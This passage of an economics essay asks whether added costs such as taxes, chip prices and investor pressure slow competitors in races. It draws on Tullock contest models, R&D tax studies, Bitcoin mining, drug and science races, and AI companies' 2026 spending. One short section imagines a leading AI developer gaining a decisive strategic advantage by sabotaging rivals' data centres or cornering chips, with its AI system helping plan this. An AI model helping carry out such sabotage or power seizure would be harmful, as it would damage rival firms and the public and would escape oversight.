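In some experiments, contestants can also agree to spend less, which competing companies usually can't do. In one that Sheremeta describes, two contestants who could talk to each other usually ended up spending close to nothing. By contrast, the higher ticket price in Innsbruck hardly reduced spending, and even an entry fee larger than the prize did not end the bidding in Irvine.

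## Estimates from other industries

Outside the laboratory, governments alter the tax treatment of company research fairly often, so economists can observe what companies do when its price changes.

### Company research

A company that pays 21 percent tax on its profits and deducts its research spending immediately pays 79 cents after tax for each dollar of research. A tax credit lowers this cost, and a delayed deduction raises it. Economists estimate the elasticity of a company's pre-tax research spending with respect to this after-tax cost.

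Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002) compared nine OECD countries between 1979 and 1997 and found, as Bozio, Irac and Py report, that a 10 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research raised company research by 10 percent in the long run but by only a little over 1 percent immediately. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) report in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* that half or more of research spending goes on the pay of scientists and engineers, and a company that dismisses them loses what they know.

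Smaller companies seem to respond more to the price of research. Guceri and Liu (2017) used British tax records to study a reform that raised the size limit for a generous tax relief, so that more companies qualified. In 2004 Canada let some small private companies claim a 35 percent tax credit on more of their research, and they then raised their research spending by 15 percent. Mohnen found that large Spanish manufacturers used tax relief more than small ones but changed their research less when its price changed.

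| Companies | Elasticity of research to its after-tax cost |
|---|---|
| Nine OECD countries, short run | −0.1 |
| Nine OECD countries, long run | −1.0 |
| Netherlands, 1996–2004, long run | −0.45 |
| France, 1981–2007, long run | −0.4 |
| Britain, after the size limit rose | −1.6 |
| Canada, small private companies | −1.5 |

These estimates measure spending on research. If a subsidy lets scientists demand higher pay, or leads companies to relabel other costs as research, spending rises by more than the amount of research.

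### The American rule of 2022

Most of this evidence concerns research that became cheaper, but in 2022 a US tax rule made research more expensive. Companies could no longer deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they paid for it. Instead, they could deduct 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four, and 10 percent in the sixth.

Cowx and colleagues give the example of a company that spends $304 million on research, the average in their sample. Under the old law, the company saved $63.8 million in tax immediately. Under the new rule, it saves $6.4 million in the first year, and its savings over all six years have a present value of $53.0 million. The after-tax cost of the research rises 4.5 percent, from $240.2 million to $251.0 million.

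Companies whose financial year ends in December faced the rule nine to eleven months before those whose year ends in September, October or November. Cowx and colleagues compared the two groups, 1,011 companies in all. In the first year, research at the December companies fell by 4.5 percent relative to the others, an elasticity of about −1, though some companies cut much more.

| Companies that faced the rule | Fall in research, relative to similar companies that did not yet |
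|---|---|
| All | 4.5% |
| The third that spent most on research relative to their assets | 11.6% |
| Companies with no foreign income | 11.4% |
| Companies whose operations used up cash | 14.0% |
| The third most short of money, judged by size and age | 26.1% |

The average may understate the response, because many executives expected Congress to repeal the rule before it cost them anything. It is also somewhat uncertain, because the estimate was the same size but no longer statistically significant when Cowx and colleagues kept only the affected companies that had disclosed the rule's effect in their accounts. Companies short of money cut significantly more than others under three of the five measures of shortage the researchers tried.

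The rule raised companies' first-year cash outlay more than their overall cost. In the example, the company's first-year outlay after tax savings rises from $240.2 million to $297.6 million, or 24 percent, but it gets most of the difference back later. A company that could not raise more money would have to cut its research by 19 percent to stay within its old budget, which is between the 14 and 26 percent in the table. The rule could also make an unprofitable company pay tax. If a company took in $100 million and spent $150 million on research, it could deduct only $15 million in the first year and would owe tax on $85 million, unless it had other costs or earlier losses to deduct.

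Companies with enough money largely kept up their research and instead bought back fewer shares and spent less on buildings and equipment. Over the whole sample, buybacks fell by about a third. An AI company could also protect its research by cutting buybacks, but spending less on equipment would not help it much, because its research needs equipment such as chips. Congress has since restored the immediate deduction for domestic research spending, though companies must still spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years, according to the Tax Foundation.

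### What an elasticity of −1 means in a race

These results are the best evidence against the claim that added costs hardly matter to competitors, but they don't contradict the contest models. Pre-tax research spending roughly measures inputs, and in a Tullock contest the elasticity of inputs to a cost that everyone faces is −1.

But many companies that are not in a race would also respond this way, so we cannot infer from an elasticity of −1 which kind of competition produced it. The contest model's more distinctive prediction is that a company responds much more strongly to a cost increase that its rivals don't face. If the price of chips rose by 1 percent for only one of the four companies in the earlier example, Stein's formulas for unequal costs imply that it would buy 2.5 percent fewer chips and each rival 0.5 percent more. A researcher who compared that company with its rivals would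 report an elasticity of −3 instead of −1.

This bias could inflate estimates from reforms that help only some competitors, such as the British one. It probably matters less for the American rule, because 918 of the 1,011 companies had December year-ends, so most rivals faced the higher cost together. However, the estimates from France and the Netherlands suggest a smaller effect. At an elasticity of −0.4, a 50 percent rise in cost would cut research by about 15 percent rather than a third.

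Unlike AI developers, most companies in these studies spread their research over many products, and several can profit in the same market, so few stand to lose everything to one rival. The cost changes studied were also small. Nobody has observed how companies that expect a very large prize respond when the price of their main input rises by half.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is much closer to the textbook contest. Bitcoin is a digital currency, and a network of computers records its transactions in batches called blocks. *Miners* run machines that guess numbers until one meets a target. The first to succeed adds the next block and receives newly created bitcoins, now 3.125 per block, plus fees from users. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares this to a lottery in which miners use computing power to produce tickets. About every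 two weeks, the software resets the *difficulty* of meeting the target so that a block still takes ten minutes on average, however many machines are running.

A Bitcoin miner that makes 1 percent of the guesses wins about 1 percent of the blocks. The prize is known in advance and does not grow with effort, since miners together receive about 450 new bitcoins a day whatever they spend. In *Bitcoin*, Arnosti and Weinberg (2022) model mining as a Tullock contest with unequal costs. They find that a miner's share of all computing power equals the percentage by which its costs are below the break-even level, so a miner with costs 10 percent below that level has 10 percent of the computing power.

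This makes miners very sensitive to costs that their rivals don't bear. If ten miners had equal costs, a tax that raised one miner's costs by 12.5 percent would drive it out. The same tax on all ten would leave their shares unchanged, and each would buy 11 percent less computing.

#### When electricity costs more

Electricity makes up 81 percent of Bitcoin miners' cash costs, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, studied miners' hourly electricity use in three zones of Texas in 2021 and 2022. *Hashprice* is what a miner earns per day from a given amount of computing power. To isolate the effect of electricity prices, Majumder used changes in wind generation, which affect electricity costs, and in the price of bitcoin, which affect mining revenue, both outside miners' control.

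| Mining revenue | Elasticity of electricity use to its price |
|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | −0.5 |
| Median | −0.3 |
| High (75th percentile) | about 0 |

The table covers hours when electricity was expensive enough for some miners to switch off. At lower prices, miners ran nearly all their machines, and the price at which they switched off was higher when mining earned more. This looks very much like a cost that has no effect until it becomes prohibitive.

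This is because miners have already paid for their machines, so a machine is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. By Cambridge's figures, at the end of 2024 an older machine earned about 8 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used, and a newer one up to 15 cents. The median miner surveyed that year paid 4.5 cents. A 50 percent rise, to 6.75 cents, would not have made it worth turning off either machine, but it would have given that miner a reason to buy fewer machines next time, which would not appear in hourly data.

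Timing also affects how miners respond. Large electricity users in Texas pay a year-long transmission charge based on how much they use when the grid is busiest between June and September, so miners can avoid it by switching off for a few hours. Majumder estimates that miners used about 9 percent less electricity on summer afternoons in 2021 and 39 percent less in 2022.

An AI chip that draws one kilowatt and rents for $2 an hour earns at least 13 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the Bitcoin machines did. No plausible electricity tax would make its owner turn it off, so a tax could only have an effect through later purchases.

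#### When the reward falls

The number of new bitcoins per block halves roughly every four years. *The economics of Bitcoin mining* (2024), by the consulting firm CRA, compares the month of the April 2024 halving with the month after. Miners' rewards fell by 46 percent, from $1,782 million to $966 million, while electricity costs went from 40 to 67 percent of rewards. Spending on electricity therefore fell by only 9 percent, from about $713 million in April to $647 million in May.

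In a Tullock contest where contestants had not yet spent anything, a cut in the prize would have reduced spending in proportion. Most bitcoin miners kept going after the cut because the remaining reward still covered their electricity. Over a longer period, computing power did respond to the value of the prize, although better machines make the comparison harder. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, the price of bitcoin rose thirteenfold and the number of new bitcoins per block fell by three quarters, so the reward in dollars roughly tripled. Computing power rose about eightfold. For spending to have kept pace with the reward, the cost of each guess would have had to fall by about 60 percent. That is plausible, because the industry's energy efficiency improved by 24 percent in the year to June 2024 alone.

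The recent downturn is a harder test. Hashprice, a miner's daily revenue for each petahash (a quadrillion guesses) per second, was about $55 at the end of 2024, by Cambridge's figures. By early December 2026 it was below $20, according to Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026). At that price, an older machine would earn less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, too little to cover electricity at 4.5 cents, while a newer one would earn 5 or 6 cents.

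Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) described miners scaling back their machines when the median listed miner's total costs, including financing, exceeded its revenue. Mining difficulty, which follows computing power, fell by about 20 percent between October 2025 and June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). But it had recovered to 145 trillion by 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). That corresponds to about 30 percent more computing power than at the end of 2024, for a daily reward worth less than half as much.

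Cheaper guesses explain part of this, but miners who already own machines and buildings also have little to gain by abandoning them. A low reward drives out the oldest machines first, and the rest can keep running for years at a return too low to have attracted the original investment.

#### When governments tax or ban it

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Cryptocarbon*, Hebous and Vernon (2023) estimate how a worldwide electricity tax on cryptocurrency miners would affect their electricity use. In their model, a higher price makes the least efficient machines unprofitable, and the price elasticity of electricity use is −0.88. A 30 percent tax cuts electricity use by 25 percent, and a tax of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which nearly doubles the price, cuts it by 45 percent. Miners' electricity bills, including the tax, would fall by 2 or 3 percent in the first case and rise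 by 4 or 5 percent in the second. As in the Tullock contest, spending would stay almost constant while inputs fell a great deal. These are calculations from machine efficiency and break-even prices, though, and no worldwide tax has been tried.

National measures mostly test whether miners can move. In 2022 Kazakhstan, which then hosted about 13 percent of the world's mining, introduced a tax of 0.2 to 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hebous and Vernon warn that a tax in one country can drive miners to countries with dirtier electricity. China banned mining in 2021. Worldwide computing power dropped sharply, and mining difficulty took 253 days to regain its earlier peak. Yet by the end of the year computing power was 18 percent higher than at the start, helped by a record bitcoin price. Hebous and Vernon cite estimates that China still had about 21 percent of the world's mining.

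AI developers depend more on particular staff, chips and customers than miners do, so moving abroad would cost them more. A miner who shuts down for a week loses that week's rewards but can return with the same odds, because each day is a new contest. An AI company that stops training for a year may be unable to catch up. Bitcoin also can't be used to estimate how raising costs affects when a race is won, because its software keeps blocks about ten minutes apart. If half of all miners quit, blocks would come more slowly for a few weeks and then return to their old pace.

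### Races to be first

Drug companies also compete for large prizes, and their costs have risen sharply. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that each approved drug cost about $2.6 billion to develop, counting failures and the cost of capital, or roughly six times as much after inflation as drugs approved in the 1980s. Yet the industry spent $83 billion on research in 2019, about ten times its yearly spending in the 1980s after inflation, according to *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Congressional Budget Office, 2021).

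The cost per drug is total spending divided by the number of drugs, so it rises when companies race harder and run more trials for the same discoveries, as well as when each trial becomes more expensive. The reward for winning also rose as drug sales grew. These figures therefore show that companies will pay a great deal for a valuable drug, but not how much they would cut research if the same trial became more expensive.

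The first drug of its kind does not have its market to itself for long. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, found that the median time before such a drug faced a competitor fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. A company that comes second can still sell its drug, and it usually has others in development. Each disease is a separate race with its own competitors, so a cost that ends one project need not remove a company from the industry. An AI developer with one main product has fewer other sources of revenue if that product fails.

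Scientists who lose a race to publish first still get most of the citations. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a shared database, often before they publish, so Hill and Stein could find teams that had independently worked on the same protein and see which published first. The losing teams were 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and they received 20 percent fewer citations. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations and the loser's gets about 80, the prize for winning is the difference of 20 citations. Two equal teams in a Tullock contest would then each spend a fifth of what they would if the loser got nothing.

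Even a prize of that size changes how scientists work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the proteins that looked most important attracted more competition, and that teams finished work on them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Neither study varied the cost of the research, and the teams mostly spent grants they could not keep as profit. A lab that loses a race can still publish and apply for another grant, so it has much less reason than a company with investors to consider whether its chance of winning justifies the cost.

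## Whether AI has one winner and how large developers think the prize is

People who argue that added costs hardly deter AI developers assume a harsher race than those among scientists or drug companies. They assume that AI companies expect a very large prize and that the winner keeps nearly all of it. The heads of these companies do talk as if falling behind would cost them a fortune. But in 2026 Meta reached the frontier within 18 months of starting a new lab, and Google was earning a great deal without a clear lead.

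### Why executives fear spending too little

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, whether the industry was about to build more data centres than it needed. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He reasoned that spare capacity would last a long time and that Google could use it elsewhere in the company.

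Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a bolder version of the argument in September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, turned out to be possible. He later told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that at the end of 2025 Meta decided to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models the money would help produce. On 12 October 2026, the day that interview appeared, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, defended her own company's spending. According to Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*, she said, "By the time you need it, it's too late."

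A company can believe all this without expecting a decisive prize. Suppose it must order chips a year ahead, at $40,000 each, and will need anywhere from 1 million to 3 million of them, with every number equally likely. A chip that it turns out to need is worth $70,000, and a spare one is worth $30,000 in some other use. Ordering one chip too few then costs the company $30,000, and ordering one too many costs $10,000. It should keep ordering until the chance that it has enough reaches

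30,000/(30,000 + 10,000) = 75 percent

which means 2.5 million chips. A 25 percent tax raises the price to $50,000, so that either mistake costs $20,000, and the company orders only enough to have an even chance. The table compares it with a company that would lose a race if it ran short, so that each chip it needs is worth $1 million.

| Value of a chip that the company needs | Chips ordered at $40,000 | Chips ordered at $50,000 |
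|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| $1 million | 2.98 million | 2.96 million |

Both companies could truthfully say that underinvesting is the greater risk, but the tax cuts one company's order by a fifth and the other's by less than 1 percent. Pichai's reason, that spare capacity keeps its value, fits the first company, and Zuckerberg's fits the second. An enormous prize weakens the tax's effect here because no company could use more than 3 million chips, and the second company already orders nearly that many. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, another chip always improves the odds, so the size of the prize V doesn't affect the percentage by which purchases fall.

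Spare chips may be worth least when a company has too many. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing capacity for significantly more than Meta had paid (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). While such offers last, building data centres is profitable even for a company with no hope of winning a race. But if demand for AI disappoints, everyone will have spare capacity at once and the offers will disappear. Google could still use some of its spare capacity for search and YouTube.

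### What the speakers have to gain

Executives make these statements to people whose support they need. Lake notes that Alphabet's shares fell more than 6 percent the day after it raised its spending plan in July 2026. An executive who has to defend such a plan has a strong reason to describe the alternative as dangerous. Researchers choosing an employer also want to hear that the company won't give up, and Meta was recruiting them with multi-million-dollar offers when Zuckerberg made his remark in 2025.

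Developers' spending is better evidence of how large they think the prize is than their statements are. In a Tullock contest, spending is proportional to the prize, so either can be calculated from the other. If four companies each committed the $100 billion to $200 billion that Zuckerberg described, the implied prize would be between $533 billion and $1,067 billion. That estimate is too high if the companies would have bought many of the chips anyway. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would use its computing capacity for advertising, subscriptions and business software as well as for training models, and if half the money went to those other uses, the implied prize would halve. For a company that has already raised as much as it can, the estimate is too low.

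Executives' remarks about exclusivity point the other way. The interview in which Zuckerberg described his bet has a chapter titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". In an August essay, he argued that society should distribute superintelligence widely instead of centralizing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). Asked what winning would look like for Alphabet, Porat talked about responsible deployment rather than who ranks first. These remarks are as self-interested as the others. A company that said it expected to have the market to itself would alarm regulators, and Meta spent most of 2026 behind the leaders, so it had reason to say that there was room for more than one.

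### Slowing down if the others do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of their paper.

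This is what one would expect from companies in a contest, because identical contestants all gain from an enforceable agreement to spend less. A company that wanted AI only for what it could sell would have less reason to like a joint pause, since it would lose months of product improvements. The remarks therefore suggest that fear of falling behind is a large part of why the companies race, but they don't show that the companies expect a single winner. In the main example in Fudenberg and Koh's paper, two companies share ongoing profits in proportion to how advanced they are, and both may still race until disaster.

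A developer also gives up nothing by promising to pause if every rival agrees. The promise reassures people who worry about AI and makes the rivals responsible for the speed of the race. Hassabis and Amodei would show their preferences more convincingly by supporting a specific inspection scheme that bound their own companies. Meta's models reached the frontier in October 2026. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) saw this as the end of hopes for a coordinated slowdown, because such efforts fail if one party won't comply and Zuckerberg wants to go faster. Meta's arrival made an agreement harder to reach, but it also made a single winner less likely.

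### How long a lead lasts

Meta founded its new AI laboratory in mid-2025 and released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, less than a year and a half later (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). A company with enough money could evidently still catch up.

It was also unclear whether any one company led in everything. When analysts asked Pichai in July 2026 whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, he said Google was still at the frontier on many attributes but conceded that it had ground to make up on coding, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*. He has an interest in giving that answer, but on Alphabet's July 2024 call he had also told analysts that the models were roughly converging on a base level of capability, which is an unflattering claim for a company that sells one.

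Followers can also match earlier results cheaply. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price.

The prize is smaller when the winner's lead is shorter. If having the best model earns a company $10 billion a month more than its nearest rival, a three-month lead is worth $30 billion and a ten-year lead is worth $1.2 trillion. In a Tullock contest among four companies, each would spend $5.6 billion competing for the three-month lead or $225 billion competing for the ten-year lead. The leader may not earn the extra $10 billion in all three months if it has to cut its prices as rivals get closer.

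Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. Companies often have better unreleased models, so the true gaps between companies may be larger than they look. Followers can also train on answers from a leader's public model, so the gaps might widen if leaders stopped releasing their best models.

Falling training costs don't by themselves erase a lead. Pilz and colleagues point out that an improvement that lets a small company train last year's best model also lets a large one train a better model than before on the same budget. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, but companies that could spend more stayed ahead.

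The value of a lead depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing and followers catch up. In chess, a slightly better program wins consistently, and in high-speed trading, a slightly faster one takes the profit before its rivals can.

Much of what customers now buy seems closer to reading digits. Pichai said in 2026 that Google was seeing "tons of demand" for its cheaper Flash models because they balance performance and cost, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the second quarter of 2026, although Google was behind on coding, Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 percent to $24.8 billion and its operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion. Part of that comes from renting out computing capacity, which Google can do no matter who has the best model.

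### The case for a decisive lead

The strongest reason to expect one winner is that AI can speed up AI research. If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead always has a system 19 percent more capable than its rival's. If instead a system twice as capable improves at twice the percentage rate, capability grows in inverse proportion to the time left before it would, in theory, become infinite. The same three-month lead then gives a growing percentage advantage as that date approaches.

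| Time left for the leader | Leader's capability compared with a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| 1 week | 14 times |

The growth would slow once research ran short of chips or had to wait for experiments to finish, and if that happened early, the gap would never get large. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that compute limits research in this way. People who expect a decisive lead and people who expect followers to keep arriving a few months later disagree mainly about whether it does.

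Even a leader with a system 14 times as capable is only three months ahead. To win for good, it has to use those months to stop its rivals from catching up. It might sabotage their data centres, buy the chips they need or give its own government a military advantage that others cannot match. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called a lead sufficient for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. History gives little reason to expect a short lead to provide one. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. A leader in AI might have more options than the United States had, though, because its system could help plan and carry out whatever it tried.

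A commercial lead could last for more ordinary reasons. Pilz and colleagues mention customers who find it costly to switch and economies of scale built with early profits. Zuckerberg told investors that companies improve a product by learning from how people use it, so the advantage compounds. He also said that companies start with different advantages in different markets, which suggests one winner in coding and perhaps another in personal assistants.

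If an ordinary lead is worth $30 billion and a decisive one $20 trillion, a small chance of a decisive lead can account for almost all of the prize's expected value.

| Chance that the lead is decisive | Expected prize |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $50 billion |
| 1 percent | $230 billion |
| 5 percent | $1,029 billion |

Nobody can measure that chance. Meta's quick arrival at the frontier is good evidence that ordinary leads are short, but weak evidence about a kind of research that has not yet happened. A founder who puts the chance at 5 percent and an investor who puts it at 0.1 percent can therefore agree about every benchmark and still disagree twentyfold about what the race is worth. A government would also probably not let a private company keep $20 trillion or the power that came with it, which lowers the prize for anyone who expects this.

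### If rivals share the market

When the winner doesn't get all the money, the effect of a cost also depends on who gets the rest. The other companies may get it, or competition may lower prices so that customers do. The table shows both cases for four companies in a Tullock contest, assuming that a company must take part to earn anything.

| | Winner gets | Each loser gets | Spending by each on the race | Largest fixed charge that all four will pay |
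|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | $1,000 billion | 0 | $187.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Rivals share the profits | $400 billion | $200 billion | $37.5 billion | $212.5 billion |
| Customers get most of the benefit | $200 billion | 0 | $37.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

In the last two rows V, the winner's gain over the losers, is only $200 billion, so each company spends a fifth as much on racing as in the first row. A licence fee of $50 billion would drive a company out only in the last row. In the row above it, rivals share the profits, so even a loser earns enough to pay the fee, and the companies waste less on trying to beat one another. A smaller prize therefore lowers the fixed charge needed to drive a company out only if competition destroys the profits instead of spreading them.

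A 50 percent tax on chips cuts the chips that companies buy for racing by a third in every row. When racing is a small share of spending, though, companies buy most of their chips to serve customers, so the effect of the tax depends on how many customers leave when prices rise. Few will leave if AI saves an office a hundred times what it costs, but chip purchases could fall by more than a third if people mostly use AI for things they could do without.

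The last row resembles a forecast by Chris Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, who argued in October 2026 that cheap Chinese open-source models would take market share and that the AI boom would probably end in massive destruction of capital in the United States. When her interviewer put this to Porat, she called it illogical to think that Google could have more demand than it can serve and yet earn no return. Her reply is persuasive about 2026, when capacity was scarce and Google Cloud's profits were rising, but less persuasive about the years after the new data centres open. Airlines, for example, have often filled their planes and still lost money because passengers could choose another airline.

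## The largest AI companies under rising prices and falling share prices

In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $700 billion of *capital expenditure* (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). During the year they faced two pressures that resemble a tax. Memory and other components became more expensive, and in the autumn investors sold the companies' shares because they doubted the spending would be profitable.

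The table draws on *Follow the CAPEX* by Fitzgerald (2026), who tallies the companies' plans every quarter. Microsoft's spending in the last column comes from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

| | Plan for 2026, in January | In July | In October | Spent from July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
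| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |

From July to September, the four companies spent 84 percent more than a year earlier. With Oracle and SpaceX included, capital expenditure was running at $1 trillion a year, three times the rate at the start of 2025, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026).

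Microsoft's planned capital expenditure fell from $190 billion in April to $170 billion in October, mostly because of an accounting change. In July the company decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which under accounting rules turns some of its future leases into a kind that doesn't count as capital expenditure. This lowered the figure to $175 billion, and Microsoft told investors that its plans were otherwise unchanged. It cut another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late. By the April accounting, the October plan would still be about $185 billion.

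### How much came from higher prices

Microsoft said in April that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion. The same purchases would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so the increases raised the total by about 15 percent. Because that total includes land and buildings, component prices probably rose by more, about a fifth. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told an analyst that she gave the $25 billion figure to help investors judge volumes.

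Meta (2026) raised its range by $10 billion in its first-quarter results, mainly because it expected components to cost more and partly to prepare data centres for later years. Amazon and Alphabet each raised their plans by about a tenth between January and July. Higher prices probably explain part of those increases too, since Hood said in July that component prices were affecting everybody about equally.

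Electricity prices matter much less. For the one-kilowatt chip in the earlier examples, which rents for $2 an hour, doubling a power price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 4 percent to the cost. Local opposition to data centres can be a bigger obstacle, because a company can't get around a ban by paying more. In July New York became the first American state to halt construction of large new data centres, for one year, amid complaints that they raise power costs and strain water supplies. Masoni (2026), in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, cites an estimate by Empirical Research that about 70 percent of projects face some opposition.

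At face value, the spending plans suggest that higher prices deter companies even less than the contest models predict. In a Tullock contest, companies keep their spending constant when prices rise, so they buy less. Meta instead raised its budget to cover the higher prices, as a company would if its price elasticity of demand were zero.

### Why higher spending doesn't show indifference to prices

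Microsoft's planned spending rose both because prices went up and because the company wanted more computing. How much it cut back in response to the price increases depends on how much it would have bought without them. Fitzgerald's January estimate was $140 billion or more. The table works backwards from the purchases in the April plan, which come to $165 billion at the old prices.

| Microsoft's elasticity | What it would have bought at the old prices | Increase over January |
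|---|---|---|
| 0 | $165 billion | 18% |
| −0.4 | $175 billion | 25% |
| −1 | $190 billion | 36% |
| −2 | $219 billion | 56% |

If the elasticity was −1, Microsoft's demand for computing grew by 36 percent in about three months, and higher prices reduced what it would have bought by 13 percent. If the elasticity was zero, an 18 percent increase in demand is enough to explain the $190 billion. Nobody can tell which case is true from that figure alone.

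Demand did grow quickly. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 43 percent in the second, and the company forecast about 45 percent for the third. But the value of Microsoft's signed contracts, excluding OpenAI's, had risen only 26 percent in a year, or about 6 percent a quarter. A 36 percent jump in demand in three months therefore looks large, and the elasticity was probably weaker than −1 over this short period. The evidence is thin, though. If Microsoft had really planned to spend $155 billion in January, an elasticity of −1 would require demand to rise only 23 percent. The $25 billion may also be measured against 2025 prices, in which case the January plan already included some of it.

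Buyers of personal computers faced the same rise in memory prices and did cut back. In April Microsoft forecast that its Windows revenue from PC makers would fall by a high-teens percentage in the following quarter, and it attributed about 6 points of that to a smaller PC market as memory costs raised prices. People can easily keep an old laptop for another year, while a cloud company with customers waiting loses revenue at once if it doesn't buy. AI companies therefore value memory more than PC buyers do at the moment, but this doesn't show that they are racing for a prize, because a cloud company that wasn't in a race would also outbid the PC makers.

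#### When sellers bear a tax

The higher prices, unlike a tax, were partly the result of the companies' own purchases. Klein describes a tight supply of chips and memory, and Microsoft expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of 2026. When buyers want more than factories can make, the price rises until some drop out, and the rest may pay much more without buying less.

The same shortage would change who pays a tax on chips. Earlier examples assumed that a 25 percent tax raises the price companies pay by 25 percent. The first row of the table instead assumes that chip makers can increase output by only about 2.5 percent when they receive 10 percent more per chip, and that buyers' elasticity is −1. Chip makers would have unsold chips if they kept their price unchanged, so they lower it until buyers want exactly as many chips as the factories make. In the second row, chip makers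 have had time to build or close factories, and output changes by about 40 percent when their price changes by 10 percent.

| Effect of a 25 percent tax on chips | Price buyers pay | Price chip makers receive | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories can hardly adjust | up 5% | down 16% | down 4% |
| Factories have years to adjust | up 20% | down 4% | down 16% |

During a shortage, a tax would take money mainly from companies such as Nvidia, Samsung and SK Hynix, and would barely affect the AI companies. A government that judged the tax by its first year would conclude that it didn't work. Its full effect would come years later, because chip makers would have built fewer factories.

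#### Getting more from each chip

The companies also responded to prices in ways that don't appear in their purchases. Microsoft said it had got more work out of the chips it already owned and had plugged in new ones faster. In June it began charging users of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, by usage, and the product's profit margins improved. Meta told investors that its Muse models were very expensive to run but that it expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A 15 percent rise in hardware prices is small compared with that expected gain.

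The price rise is also small compared with the growth of computing capacity. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity grows by 15 percent in six weeks, so even with fixed budgets the price rise would have set the companies back only about six weeks.

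Economists would need a price change unrelated to demand to properly measure the elasticity of AI companies' purchases. They can't use the 2026 price rise because it came from a shortage that the AI companies had helped to cause. Still, the 15 percent increase in costs was nowhere near enough to stop the largest companies from expanding.

### What investors did in October

On 28 October Alphabet reported that it had spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in three months and that its *free cash flow*, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion. Its shares fell by as much as 13 percent, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to Subhani.

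*Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Alphabet missed analysts' expectations for revenue and for operating profit, which was $40.6 billion instead of the expected $43.2 billion. Analysts had expected capital expenditure of $55.1 billion, more than Alphabet spent, so the fall in its share price does not look like a penalty for spending too much. Part of the negative cash flow came from a European Commission fine and from an inventory of chip systems that Alphabet was preparing to sell.

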